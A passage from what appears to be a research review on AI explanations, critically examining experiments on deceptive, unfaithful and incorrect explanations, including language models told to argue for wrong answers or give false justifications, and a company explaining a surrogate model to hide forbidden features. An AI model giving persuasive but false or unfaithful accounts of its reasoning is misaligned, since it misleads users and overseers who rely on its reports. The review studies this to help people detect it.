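Another 610 people did the same task with trivia statements, but explanations had no significant additional effect. A wrong label alone raised belief in false statements from 2.29 to 3.48 and lowered belief in true ones from 3.81 to 2.43. Perhaps most people had no opinion about the trivia and believed the AI's label, so an explanation could add little.

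Danry and colleagues also found that people changed their headline ratings by an average of 0.68 points after a deceptive explanation and 0.39 after an honest one. They conclude that deceptive explanations are more persuasive, but this difference doesn't show that people find a false argument more convincing than a true one. Most people started out leaning towards the truth, so honest explanations had less room to move them. For example, someone who rates a false headline at 2 can move one point towards the truth and three points away from it. After a deceptive explanation, the average rating of a false headline was still below the midpoint of the scale.

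### Logic, reflection and self-rated knowledge

Some of the deceptive explanations were logically valid, meaning that if the explanation were true, the label would have to be correct. For example, suppose the false headline "New bridge closes a week after opening" is labeled true. The explanation "engineers found cracks and shut the bridge seven days after it opened" is valid, even though it is false. An explanation that the bridge cost twice its budget would be invalid even if the bridge did cost that much.

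People believed false headlines about a quarter of a point less when the explanation was invalid than when it was valid, which roughly cancels the effect of adding an explanation. Validity made no clear difference for true headlines or for trivia. The false-headline result is uncertain, partly because each headline had only one deceptive explanation. People therefore saw valid and invalid explanations on different headlines, and the headlines themselves may account for the difference. The paper also says the analysis covers only people who saw explanations, but the results table lists as many ratings as the whole headline experiment.

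Danry and colleagues recommend teaching people to spot invalid arguments. This may help, but not with the argument about the engineers and the cracks, which is valid. A reader can reject it only by knowing, or looking up, what happened to the bridge.

People who tend to think carefully were not clearly better protected either. Participants answered three puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures whether someone resists the first answer that comes to mind, and their scores did not significantly predict how far wrong labels or deceptive explanations moved them. However, three puzzles are a crude measure and could easily miss a modest effect.

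The paper reports that people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic may be more susceptible to deceptive explanations. In the full model, a person one standard deviation above average in self-rated knowledge believed false headlines 0.16 points less than the average person after a wrong label, but only 0.05 points less after a wrong label with an explanation. The explanations removed most of their advantage but did not make them more gullible than the average person. Participants rated their knowledge after seeing the AI's feedback, so a confident explanation may have made some of them feel better informed.

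### Predictions that users can hardly check

People could use some general knowledge to judge the headlines, but Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Unexplainable*, chose tasks for which most people have almost no knowledge to rely on. Their 162 participants predicted whether a patient had a high risk of stroke, whether it would rain the next day at a place in Australia, or whether a water source was safe to drink. Each person made eight predictions, saw what an AI system predicted, and decided whether to switch.

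The system was a random classifier, and the researchers picked cases so that it was right exactly half the time. One group saw only its predictions, while the other also saw explanations that a simple program built from similar cases in the data. One explanation stated that 86.36% of people with similar values had a low risk of stroke. Others listed features that would supposedly have changed the prediction if they had been different. The explanations were unrelated to how the system made its predictions, so they were bogus explanations in Spillner and colleagues' sense.

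When the system disagreed with someone's first prediction, an explanation multiplied the odds of switching by 2.18. For example, if a third of people would have switched without an explanation, about half would switch with one. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.04 to 4.56, so the true effect could be tiny or very large. Explanations also made people more confident in their final predictions and raised their reported trust in the system. They multiplied the odds of a higher trust rating by 2.68 and roughly doubled the odds of a higher rating on a question about letting the system do the rest of the work alone.

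Sadeghi and colleagues found no significant evidence for their hypothesis that explanations would sway the least confident people most. People with little confidence mostly switched answers with or without an explanation. The largest increase was among people who felt fairly confident. Under 25% of them switched without an explanation and over 50% with one, though this pattern could be due to chance.

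The paper does not report separate results for right and wrong predictions, so we can't tell whether the explanations made people worse at judging them. They might even have helped. An explanation built from similar patients can't show how a random classifier reached its prediction, but it is real evidence about the patient. In the experiment's 12 cases, four of the six predictions with figures on similar cases were right, compared with two of the six with a list of features to change. Although the explanations were entirely unfaithful, a reader who noticed this pattern could have used them to do better than chance.

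### Arguments for wrong exam answers

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, separated right answers from wrong ones. They showed 205 people 40 multiple-choice exam questions, each with an AI's answer and a short explanation. The answer was wrong on 30 of them. The language model Llama 3.3 wrote explanations arguing for whichever answer it was given, and the researchers filtered out the least convincing ones. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for their rating.

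| Main reason for the rating | Share of ratings (wrong answers) | Share of ratings (right answers) | Trust (wrong answers) | Trust (right answers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 65.0% | 64.5% | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Own knowledge | 19.9% | 24.6% | 4.47 | 5.76 |
| Attitude to AI | 14.4% | 10.6% | 4.03 | 3.98 |

When people relied on the explanation, they trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones. The difference was 0.06 points on a seven-point scale, which was not statistically significant. That alone does not show that trust was equal, because a small or noisy experiment can miss a real difference. But the confidence interval, −0.05 to 0.18, rules out all but a small difference.

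Fan and colleagues go too far when they infer that people cannot detect wrong answers when the explanations are persuasive. Participants' own reports determined which row of the table they were counted in. Someone who spots a wrong answer will probably credit their own knowledge, so the first row leaves out many of these cases. Across all ratings, trust was 0.37 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

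The ratings also may not reliably predict what people would do. Participants rated how much they trusted the explanation, not the answer, and didn't have to accept or reject anything. A person might give a well-written explanation a 5 and still choose a different answer.

The experiment also did not include answers without explanations, so it cannot show that the explanations raised trust in wrong answers. People who ignored every explanation and could not tell which answers were right would also have rated right and wrong answers about the same. The headline and stroke experiments are better evidence of persuasion because each had a group that saw no explanations.

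The average conceals large differences between questions. On easy questions, trust was 3.69 for wrong answers and 4.98 for right ones. On hard questions it was slightly higher for wrong answers, at 4.73 compared with 4.53. Subjects differed as well:

| Subject | Trust (wrong answers) | Trust (right answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
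| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |

Fan and colleagues also varied the reasoning, evidence, tone and layout of the explanations. Citations and statistics raised trust in nearly every subject, and a neutral tone usually did better than flattery or sympathy. They conclude that misleading explanations work best when they resemble expert communication. Their ranking of specific combinations is much less reliable. About 7,500 ratings were spread across 126 possible combinations, so each combination had around 60 on average, only 15 of them for right answers. With so few ratings, some combinations would show large gaps by chance.

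### Reasoning traces and two-sided arguments

Palod and colleagues asked high-school graduates to judge answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. One group saw the answers without explanations. The problems were meant to be too hard for participants to solve but not too hard to follow. Each person judged eight answers by the model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

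The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other groups also saw either R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of it, a one-sided argument that the answer was correct, or arguments for and against the answer. The table adds sensitivity (d') and response bias (c), calculated from the acceptance rates in the paper. A higher d' means people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a more negative c means they were more willing to accept any answer.

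| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| One-sided argument | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures do not support this conclusion about traces. People who saw traces accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw no explanation, but accepted many more right ones. They were as good at telling right answers from wrong ones as people who saw two-sided arguments. Traces made people more willing to accept answers in general, so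 they were persuasive, but they also seem to have been informative.

The paper also states that traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased false trust compared with showing the answer alone. Yet in its table, the false trust rate was highest, at 47.3%, for people who saw only the answer. It was 43.9% with one-sided arguments, 41.9% with traces and 40.9% with arguments on both sides. One-sided arguments raised the share of wrong answers that people accepted by about four percentage points, but the false trust rate fell because acceptance of right answers rose by about 14 points.

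All of these differences are uncertain. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the standard error of a difference between two groups is about seven percentage points, as large as the apparent benefit of showing both sides. Traces and two-sided arguments each raised d' by around 0.4 over showing the answer alone, but the standard error of a difference in d' is about 0.25, so these gains are suggestive at best. The gap between traces and two-sided arguments is negligible. The paper reports no significance tests for these differences. The experiment gives some reason to think that two-sided arguments help, but no reason to prefer them to traces for telling right answers from wrong ones.

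The pattern was similar among people who said they could not solve the problem and so depended most on the explanation. They judged 58.9% of answers correctly when shown traces, 56.7% when shown arguments on both sides and 46.7% when shown only the answer.

After each problem, people said whether the trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They accepted 87% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they didn't. The paper's figures imply that 45% of the answers with helpful traces were wrong, compared with 56% of those with unhelpful ones. An unhelpful trace was therefore a weak sign of a wrong answer, but people treated it as a strong one.

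### When persuasion outruns information

Explanations can help people judge answers only if explanations of wrong answers differ noticeably from explanations of right ones. In mathematics they often do, because a derivation of a wrong result must contain a mistake, and a reader who could not have produced the derivation may still find it. This could be why even one-sided arguments seemed to improve sensitivity a little on the entrance-exam problems, and why people in the experiment by Fan and colleagues trusted wrong answers in mathematics and logic about a point less than right ones.

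A false statement about anatomy or a company's finances may have no visible flaw. To recognize it as false, readers have to look up the facts or already know them, as many people probably did for the questions on politics and history. If readers can do neither, a skilled writer can make explanations for right and wrong answers look the same. The explanations can then make people more or less willing to accept answers, but can't help them tell which answers are right. The risk is greatest when the writer is told to defend a given answer, because the argument will sound confident whether or not the answer is correct.

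As with the loan officer, persuasive explanations can still help people if the AI is usually right. When half the answers were wrong, people who saw arguments for both sides judged 60% of answers correctly, and people who saw one-sided arguments judged 58% correctly. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, the one-sided group would judge 71% correctly and the other group 66%.

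Requiring faithful explanations would not remove the problem. If a model misremembers a formula, uses it, and writes it down in its reasoning trace, the trace faithfully shows how the model reached its wrong answer. A reader who doesn't know the correct formula may well find the trace convincing.

Unfaithful explanations do a different kind of harm: they mislead people about how the AI reached its answer, even when the answer is right. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, participants called 83% of the one-sided arguments helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, but only 57% of the traces. A different model had written those arguments from only the question and the answer, so they could not describe how R1 had worked.

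Explanations that don't reflect how the AI worked can still lead people towards the truth. In the headline experiment, the researchers fixed the labels in advance, so neither the honest nor the deceptive explanations reflected how the labels were chosen. A ban on unfaithful explanations would have removed both kinds and left the wrong labels in place.

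## Whether people can tell that an explanation is unfaithful

Suppose a second lender ignores postcodes and refuses everyone who earns less than £35,000. Anna, who earns £30,000, sends both lenders the same application. Both refuse her and write that her income is too low. Only the second lender's explanation is faithful, because the first would have approved her if she had lived across the road. Anna can't tell which lender misled her, because both gave her the same explanation.

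Care and intelligence are not enough for a user to tell whether an explanation is faithful. Faithfulness depends on how the model works, and a user normally sees only the input, the output and the explanation. A wrong answer can be easier to spot, because the user can sometimes check it against the facts.

Readers who know what information the model had can still rule out some explanations. But nobody in the Eurovision experiment commented when an explanation cited something the AI had no data on.

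### The bouncer problem

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare a company that explains its decisions online to a nightclub bouncer. The bouncer turns people away because of their skin colour but tells one of them that the reason is their white shoes. That person can check that they are wearing white shoes and that the bouncer won't let them in, but not whether he refuses everyone in white shoes.

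Le Merrer and Trédan prove that a company can always mislead a customer who sees only one decision and one explanation. The company invents a second model that uses only permitted features and gives this customer the same result, then explains that model instead of the real one. Such a model always exists. For a customer who was refused, the simplest one refuses anyone whose permitted features exactly match the customer's and accepts everyone else.

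Less contrived models are also easy to find. Among yes-or-no models that use only permitted features, each one that refuses the customer has an opposite that accepts them, so exactly half would serve the company's purpose. The explanation fits the customer's details and the decision, so the customer has no grounds for rejecting it.

Comparing two decisions can reveal that an explanation is false. A model that uses only permitted features must make the same decision for two people who share those features. If it accepts one and refuses the other, it must be using something else. Le Merrer and Trédan call this an incoherent pair, and they prove that every model that relies on forbidden features has at least one, because otherwise changing those features would never change a decision.

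Anna might learn, for example, that the first lender approved Ellen, who also earns £30,000 but lives across the road. Ellen's approval contradicts the claim that £30,000 is too little. The lender could avoid the contradiction by telling Anna that she would have succeeded with £45,000, which is true whether or not Ellen is approved. Comparing herself with Ellen would then show Anna that something besides income mattered, but not that the letter was false.

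Incoherent pairs can be rare. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 neural networks on German credit records and treated four features as forbidden: employment, age, being a foreigner, and a combined entry for sex and marital status. Replacing all four of an applicant's values with those of another real applicant changed the decision in 4.25% of cases, and replacing only sex and marital status changed it in 0.27%.

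If a share p of pairs is incoherent, the chance of missing them all in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The paper says a user would need 160 to 2,555 tests, depending on the feature, to be 99% confident of finding one, but those figures correspond to 99.9% confidence. For 99%, 107 to 1,704 tests would be enough. Few individuals could submit even that many applications, and a company can limit how many it accepts.

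Failing to find an incoherent pair doesn't prove that the company is honest. A model with an incoherence rate of 0.27% would pass all 107 tests about three times out of four.

### Whether readers notice a false explanation

People might suspect that an explanation is false even when they cannot prove it. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to imagine they were reporters using an AI assistant to write headlines. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 suggested headlines with various kinds of justification. The researchers had told the model to make some of the justifications false.

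When people rated each response alone, the kind of justification did not significantly affect how much they trusted the assistant. When they ranked responses side by side, they placed false justifications below ordinary ones, but above a response that gave no reason and merely claimed that the model had thought carefully.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that people may be able to identify misleading replies when they can compare several, but are poor at catching deception in a single reply. The experiment doesn't establish either point. The researchers assumed that the ordinary justifications were faithful without measuring it. A model told to give a false reason may also write a less relevant or less sensible one, and people may have ranked it lower for that reason. A ranking can also reveal slight preferences that a five-point scale misses, because people must choose between responses they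 would have scored the same. The researchers also didn't ask participants to look for false explanations.

Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020) also report in *Deceptive AI Explanations* that people can collectively detect deception. They recruited 200 people to judge 25 film reviews each, and kept 140 after removing those who answered very quickly or always gave the same answer. Each review came with a classifier's verdict, positive or negative, and highlights on the words that supported it. On a scale from 1 to 5, people's average agreement that the verdict was correct was 3.74 in the honest cases and 3.58 in the deceptive ones.

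That difference is statistically significant but too small to help an individual reader. The experiment also seems to have tested how well people notice wrong answers more than how well they notice unfaithful explanations. In the example that the paper prints, the researchers reversed the verdict, highlighted the words that supported the reversed verdict, and asked whether the verdict was correct, not whether the highlights were faithful. Even as a test of noticing wrong answers, the result is discouraging, since most people can tell whether a reviewer liked a film.

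Schneider and colleagues tested whether software could detect unfaithful highlights. They left important words out of the highlights or added random noise to the importance scores, then trained neural networks to recognise the altered explanations. When the changes were slight, the networks were rarely more than 60% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. Once the changes were large enough, accuracy exceeded 90%.

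The researchers trained these networks on explanations they had labelled as honest or altered. Ordinary users don't have such labels. The researchers also tried a method that doesn't need them, in which they trained 35 similar models on the reported decisions and checked whether the suspect explanations looked unusual compared with the explanations for those models. This method also missed small alterations. The people and the software did different tasks, so the results can't show which is better at detecting unfaithful explanations.

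In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested this more directly by surveying 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw charts with rearranged feature names, which made the least important features appear to be the most important. They were about as confident that the explanations were reasonable as those who saw the correct charts, but less confident that the model was reasonable.

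The models were the same for both groups, so people had noticed something odd but blamed the model instead of the explanation. Their mistake is understandable, since either a bad model or a bad explanation can produce a strange chart. Few participants mentioned any suspicion in their written answers, and on average participants considered the model ready to use.

Many of them also misread the charts. Even with a tutorial, at most 5.6% accurately described what the score axis represented. Kaur and colleagues also watched 11 data scientists explore data with planted faults. In one case, they had replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, which produced a spike in the chart. Only four of the 11 questioned it. One of the others said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

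### Whether people know when they have understood

People might not recognise an unfaithful explanation but still notice that they have learned nothing from it. Baer and colleagues ran a relevant experiment, although they mainly wanted to measure how much accurate explanations help people understand an AI. The 200 participants looked at wavy lines and predicted whether a simulated AI would label each one A or B. The label depended on whether a particular short stretch of the line contained a peak or a dip.

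Highlights were supposed to show where that stretch was. One group saw them in the right place, while for the other groups the researchers moved them sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted area was correct. The task had no real-world subject, so participants couldn't rely on what they already knew.

| Highlighted area that was correct | Predictions that were right | People who named the real rule |
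|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was clearly lower when the highlights were 70% correct than when they were fully correct, but it hardly fell further at 55%. Baer and colleagues interpret the results as a threshold, somewhere between 70% and 100% correctness, below which explanations largely stop helping. Nobody in the two lowest groups got more than 75% of the predictions right, and guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The group with fully correct highlights split into people who did very well and people who were close to guessing.

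But the averages also fit accuracy declining steadily until people are only guessing. Accuracy dropped by 6.6 points between the 100% and 85% levels and by 8.1 points between the 85% and 70% levels, and the first drop could be due to chance. At the 70% level, people were only 4.4 points above guessing, so accuracy could hardly have fallen further.

People could also predict the AI's labels without knowing its rule. In the group with fully correct highlights, 23 people got at least 80% of the predictions right. When Baer and colleagues asked these 23 what pattern the AI used, 12 named the real one, nine named a wrong one, such as the overall trend of the line, and two named none. Some of the other 11 may have understood the rule but struggled to put it into words. Others may have learned to use the highlights without knowing what the AI was responding to, in which case they could predict the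 AI well and still accept a false account of how it worked.

How well people thought they understood the AI was a poor guide to their accuracy. Participants' ratings of the explanations, including how well they understood the AI, correlated with their accuracy only when the highlights were fully correct, and those correlations were no higher than 0.43. In the group whose highlights were 55% correct, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of the group with fully correct highlights.

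Part of the reason is that nearly everyone in the two lowest groups was guessing, so the differences between their scores were mostly luck, which no rating could have predicted. That doesn't explain the result at 85%, where some people did well but most ratings were unrelated to accuracy. Nearly correct highlights may make people feel they have found a pattern, whether or not it is the real one, but the experiment did not test this.

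Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which parts of a reasoning trace influenced later parts. To measure this influence, they removed one sentence at a time from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 traces on simple school mathematics and recorded whether the model then wrote a different sentence at a later point.

The researchers then asked 80 graduates 50 questions each. Each question showed four sentences and asked which one a later sentence depended on. It also showed how the later sentence would begin without the correct sentence. Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody reached 50%. Participants with a background in science or technology did no better than the rest. Even on questions where at least half the participants agreed, the most popular answer was right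 only about 40% of the time.

The test may make people look worse at following traces than they are. In one example, someone could follow the arithmetic perfectly and still answer wrongly. The model wrote "Each sprint is 60 meters" while calculating how far a runner goes in a week. An earlier sentence gave the same distance, but removing it made no difference, presumably because the model could still read the distance in the problem. The right answer was a remark about breaking the problem down step by step, because removing it changed how the model began its next sentence.

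Even so, the experiment shows that people can't reliably tell what influenced a model by reading its trace as they would a person's argument. Participants scored 20.9% on traces from Qwen-3, which is worse than guessing, so something about the sentences must have led them to the wrong answers.

### Time and attention

The participants in these experiments had a reason to study the explanations, but people may barely look at them in everyday use. When Spillner and colleagues asked people to predict which students would drop out, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation in 44.8% of cases. That figure may include people who saw only the AI's suggestion, but many who did see explanations also read them quickly.

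Participants made their final decision in about half the time when the AI agreed with their first answer, compared with when it disagreed. People may therefore pay least attention to an unfaithful explanation when the AI's answer seems right. For example, Carla's lender refused her a loan because of her postcode but told her that her income was too low. A loan officer who already thought she was a bad risk would have little reason to study that explanation.

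Reading for longer may not be enough to tell that an explanation is unfaithful. In the experiment on reasoning traces, people spent an average of 52 seconds on each question, and those who took longer over a question were no more likely to get it right. In the experiment on students, 75% of final decisions made within two seconds were right, compared with 67% of those that took more than 20 seconds. People probably took longer over harder cases, so the difference doesn't mean that extra thought made their decisions worse.

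### What could help people detect unfaithful explanations

Comparing cases has the strongest theoretical support, because an incoherent pair proves that a model uses something it shouldn't. It is most useful to people who see many decisions. For example, Anna's lender might claim to approve everyone who earns at least £25,000. If 100 people apply and the lender refuses five of them because of their postcodes, even though they earn that much, each of the five refusals contradicts the claim. Anna sees only her own decision, but a loan officer who sees 20 of the 100 at random has a 68% chance of seeing at least one of these contradictions.

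A company may present its rules as an approximation and dismiss a few contradictions as unavoidable errors. Checking more cases may not reveal an unusual number of errors either, as Aïvodji and colleagues found with fairwashed rules. None of these experiments tested whether ordinary users can find incoherent pairs or recognise what they mean. The headline experiment is weaker support for comparing explanations, because it showed people several side by side and users usually get only one.

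People need domain knowledge to detect some lies. Schneider and colleagues give the example of a classifier that always calls cats dogs and dogs cats, with explanations to match. Someone who doesn't know what a cat is could never catch it, however many examples they saw. But domain knowledge mainly helps people judge whether an explanation is plausible. An experienced loan officer might find the false reason for refusing Anna's loan more believable than the true one. Knowing which inputs the model receives may be more useful, because it can rule out an explanation that sounds sensible.

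The evidence on whether expertise helps people spot unfaithful explanations is weak. In the survey by Kaur and colleagues, people with more machine-learning experience were slightly more sceptical of both the explanations and the models. This is a difference in response bias, and the analysis doesn't show that they were better at telling rearranged charts from correct ones. Familiarity with AI made no clear difference to how well people judged the reasoning traces. Baer and colleagues designed their experiment so that subject knowledge would be no use, so it can't show whether such knowledge helps in other settings.

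There is even less evidence that repeated cases and feedback help. Everyone in the experiment by Baer and colleagues practised with feedback on the AI's actual labels. Only the group with fully correct highlights achieved an average accuracy reliably above guessing, which it did by the seventh round. People in the other groups had just as many chances to notice that the highlights weren't helping, yet more than a third of those in the two lowest groups still believed that they understood the AI. The experiment had no comparison group without practice or feedback, so it can't show how much either one helped.

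People also learned from this feedback only whether they had predicted the AI's output, not whether the highlights were faithful. A lender's staff may eventually learn whether a borrower repaid, but the outcome doesn't show whether the explanation gave the real reason for the decision. To train people to recognise unfaithful explanations, researchers would need examples from models whose workings are already known. They could use the same examples to measure people's sensitivity, which none of these experiments did.

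## What incorrect explanations do to decisions and learning

A bad explanation can do damage even when the AI's answer is right. A loan officer may overrule a sound refusal because the reason given for it is foolish, and a trainee may learn the wrong lesson from the explanation. To measure this damage, researchers have to vary the explanation separately from the answer. In most experiments, an "incorrect" explanation is one that gets a fact wrong or doesn't fit the AI's answer, which is not the same as being unfaithful.

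### Identifying birds

In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) asked 136 people to name the bird species in 12 photographs, first alone and then with an AI's answer and explanation. Each person saw three birds for each of the four combinations of right or wrong answer and correct or incorrect explanation. A short test sorted participants into 83 experts and 53 non-experts.

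About half of the participants read a description of the bird's markings. The description counted as correct if it matched the species the AI had named. The rest saw the three training photographs that the software rated most similar. These counted as correct if all three showed the named species.

The non-experts correctly named only 6% to 8% of the birds on their own. With the AI, which was right half the time, they named about 49% when the explanations were correct, 43% when the descriptions were incorrect and 37% when the photographs showed other species. Accuracy fell partly because they rejected correct advice. When the AI was right and their own first answer was wrong, they switched to its answer 26 percentage points less often if the photographs were incorrect.

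Experts did better with the AI (55% to 57%) than either they or the AI did alone, but when the AI was wrong, photographs that matched its answer misled them. Experts who started with the right answer kept it 57% of the time when the photographs didn't match the AI's wrong answer, but only 29% of the time when they did. Three matching photographs presumably made the wrong answer look well supported. Non-experts started with so few right answers that the experiment can hardly show whether the AI led them to abandon any.

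Some of the "incorrect" photographs were useful. When the AI mistook a Tennessee warbler for an orange-crowned warbler, for example, all three photographs showed Tennessee warblers. These photographs may also have reflected fairly faithfully what the model had detected in the image. The combinations also used different birds, so part of each gap may come from some species being harder to identify than others.

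### Logic puzzles

In *Explanations considered harmful*, Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024) gave 22 master's students 19 logic puzzles and a simulated ChatGPT. Thirteen of its answers were right, but six of those came with an irrelevant reason. In one puzzle, the AI correctly discarded "flowers" from a list, but its explanation was that the other words were colours, when they were names of flowers.

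Students did much worse on these six puzzles than on the seven with right answers and sound explanations. A randomly chosen score from the sound set would be higher than one from the misleading set about 79% of the time. Students' confidence was not significantly lower on the misleading set.

Cabitza and colleagues suggest that a bad explanation makes good advice look bad, which they call the "XAI halo effect". This fits better than their other suggestion, that the explanations satisfied the students, who therefore didn't check the advice. The advice was right, so students who simply followed it would have answered correctly. However, the two sets contained different puzzles, and the six may just have been harder.

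### Highlights in the wrong place

*The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) avoided that problem by using matching images with and without explanations. In two experiments with 30 people each, participants had five seconds to decide whether a tray of 81 chocolate bars contained a faulty one. A simulated AI first told them whether it had found a fault. In half of the trials, a red box also marked the supposed fault. The second experiment used only the hardest type of fault to see. The table shows how often people were wrong.

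| What the AI did | Experiment 1: verdict only | Experiment 1: with box | Experiment 2: verdict only | Experiment 2: with box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported a real fault and boxed it | 19.3% | 5.0% | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Reported a real fault but boxed a sound bar | 17.2% | 27.4% | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Reported a fault where there was none | 7.9% | 8.1% | 9.5% | 6.7% |

Eye tracking helps to explain the middle row. In the second experiment, people with a misplaced box searched the rest of the tray for 1.6 seconds, compared with 2.6 seconds without a box. They looked at the real fault in 54% of trials, compared with 75% without a box.

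They had a reason to stop early, because when the AI raised a false alarm, the box was also empty. People who saw the box decided about a second faster without making significantly more mistakes. They were using the explanation to check the advice, as advocates of explainable AI recommend. This check fails when the AI is right and only the box is wrong.

The boxes still reduced total errors in the second experiment from 24.3% to 12.5%, because 47% of trays had a correctly placed box and only 10% had a misplaced one. A factory that monitored only total errors would see this improvement and could miss that the boxes made inspectors less accurate on some trays.

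### What people learn from a wrong explanation

In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) tested whether the harm from incorrect explanations continues after the AI's help ends. They taught 160 people the main features of three architectural styles (Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian), then had them classify six buildings alone, 12 with or without AI help, and six more alone. The language model GPT-4o always named the right style. Its incorrect explanations cited details visible in the picture but attributed features of another style to the building. Afterwards, participants described each style in their own words, and a language model scored the descriptions.

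| Group (40 people each) | Right during the main task | Right alone afterwards | Score for descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| AI's answer only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Answer and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Answer and incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

During the main task, people with incorrect explanations scored 6.5 points lower than people with correct ones, a statistically significant difference of about 0.53 standard deviations (p = 0.021). Once the AI was gone, they scored 9.2 points lower (about 0.39 standard deviations), or roughly half a building out of six, but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.085).

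Spitzer and colleagues nevertheless conclude that incorrect explanations impair people's ability to do the task alone. They base this on how far scores fell when the AI's help ended, which was 22.7 points after incorrect explanations, 22.5 after answers alone and 20.0 after correct explanations. Most of each drop comes from losing an assistant that was always right, and the 2.7-point difference between incorrect and correct explanations is about half its standard error. People who had read incorrect explanations also did better afterwards than people who had never had the AI.

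The paper calls the harm a *misinformation effect*, a term from memory research. Elizabeth Loftus and others found that people who receive false information about an event may later misremember it. Similarly, someone might absorb a false reason and apply it to the next case. Suppose a person reads that a building is Art Nouveau because of its zigzag ornament, which is an Art Deco feature. They classify this building correctly but learn a rule that will fail on others.

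The descriptions provide some evidence for this. People who had read incorrect explanations described the styles less accurately than people who had seen only the AI's answers (p = 0.046). Their descriptions were not significantly less accurate than those of the group with correct explanations or the group without AI. The session took about 15 minutes, which is too short to show whether false beliefs last.

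Good explanations may not teach much either. *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024) found that explanations improved people's image classification while they worked with an AI but had no notable lasting benefit. The explanations also made people more likely to follow the AI's wrong answers.

### Clinicians and biased models

An accurate explanation of a bad model should, in theory, warn the user. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who made diagnoses from written cases of patients with respiratory failure. Some of the AI models were deliberately biased. Half of the clinicians also saw image explanations showing what the model had relied on.

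Clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they used an ordinary model with explanations. Biased models seriously lowered their accuracy, and explanations did not restore it. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the highlights in those explanations clearly showed the models using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

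The chocolate inspectors reacted to an empty box, but the clinicians apparently made little use of highlights on the wrong part of an image. This is perhaps because anyone can see at a glance that a chocolate bar is intact, while a clinician has to work out what the highlighted area means for the diagnosis and may assume that the model has found something subtle there.

Later medical evidence also suggests that image explanations add little. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% when working alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a saliency map. The gain from adding the saliency map was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias, so the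 medical evidence as a whole is weak.

### Whether explanations expose unfair advice

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked people to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time. They trained one model to be biased against women and another to be biased against graduates of women's colleges. The college was a proxy for gender, much as a postcode can be for race. Some participants saw how much each feature had contributed to the model's prediction.

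These explanations helped people notice the bias when the model used gender, but not when it used the college. In both cases, the explanations made people agree more with the biased predictions, even when people recognised that the model was unfair, so their decisions became less fair.

Information about the model as a whole helped participants with the proxy. Midway through, the researchers told participants that the model favoured one gender, and told some of them which colleges were strongly associated with women. People who had both facts, or who had only the first but also saw explanations, were more likely to recognise the unfairness and made more favourable predictions for the disadvantaged group. They could hardly have worked out the bias for themselves, because in each set of ten applicants the model predicted on-time repayment for two of the five women and three of the five men.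 But the disclosure also signalled to participants that fairness mattered, and some may have changed their answers for that reason alone.

People who notice bias in a model don't always correct it well. Goyal and colleagues cite an experiment by Schoeffer and others in which people who thought a model was unfair overruled it more often, even when this made the outcome less fair.

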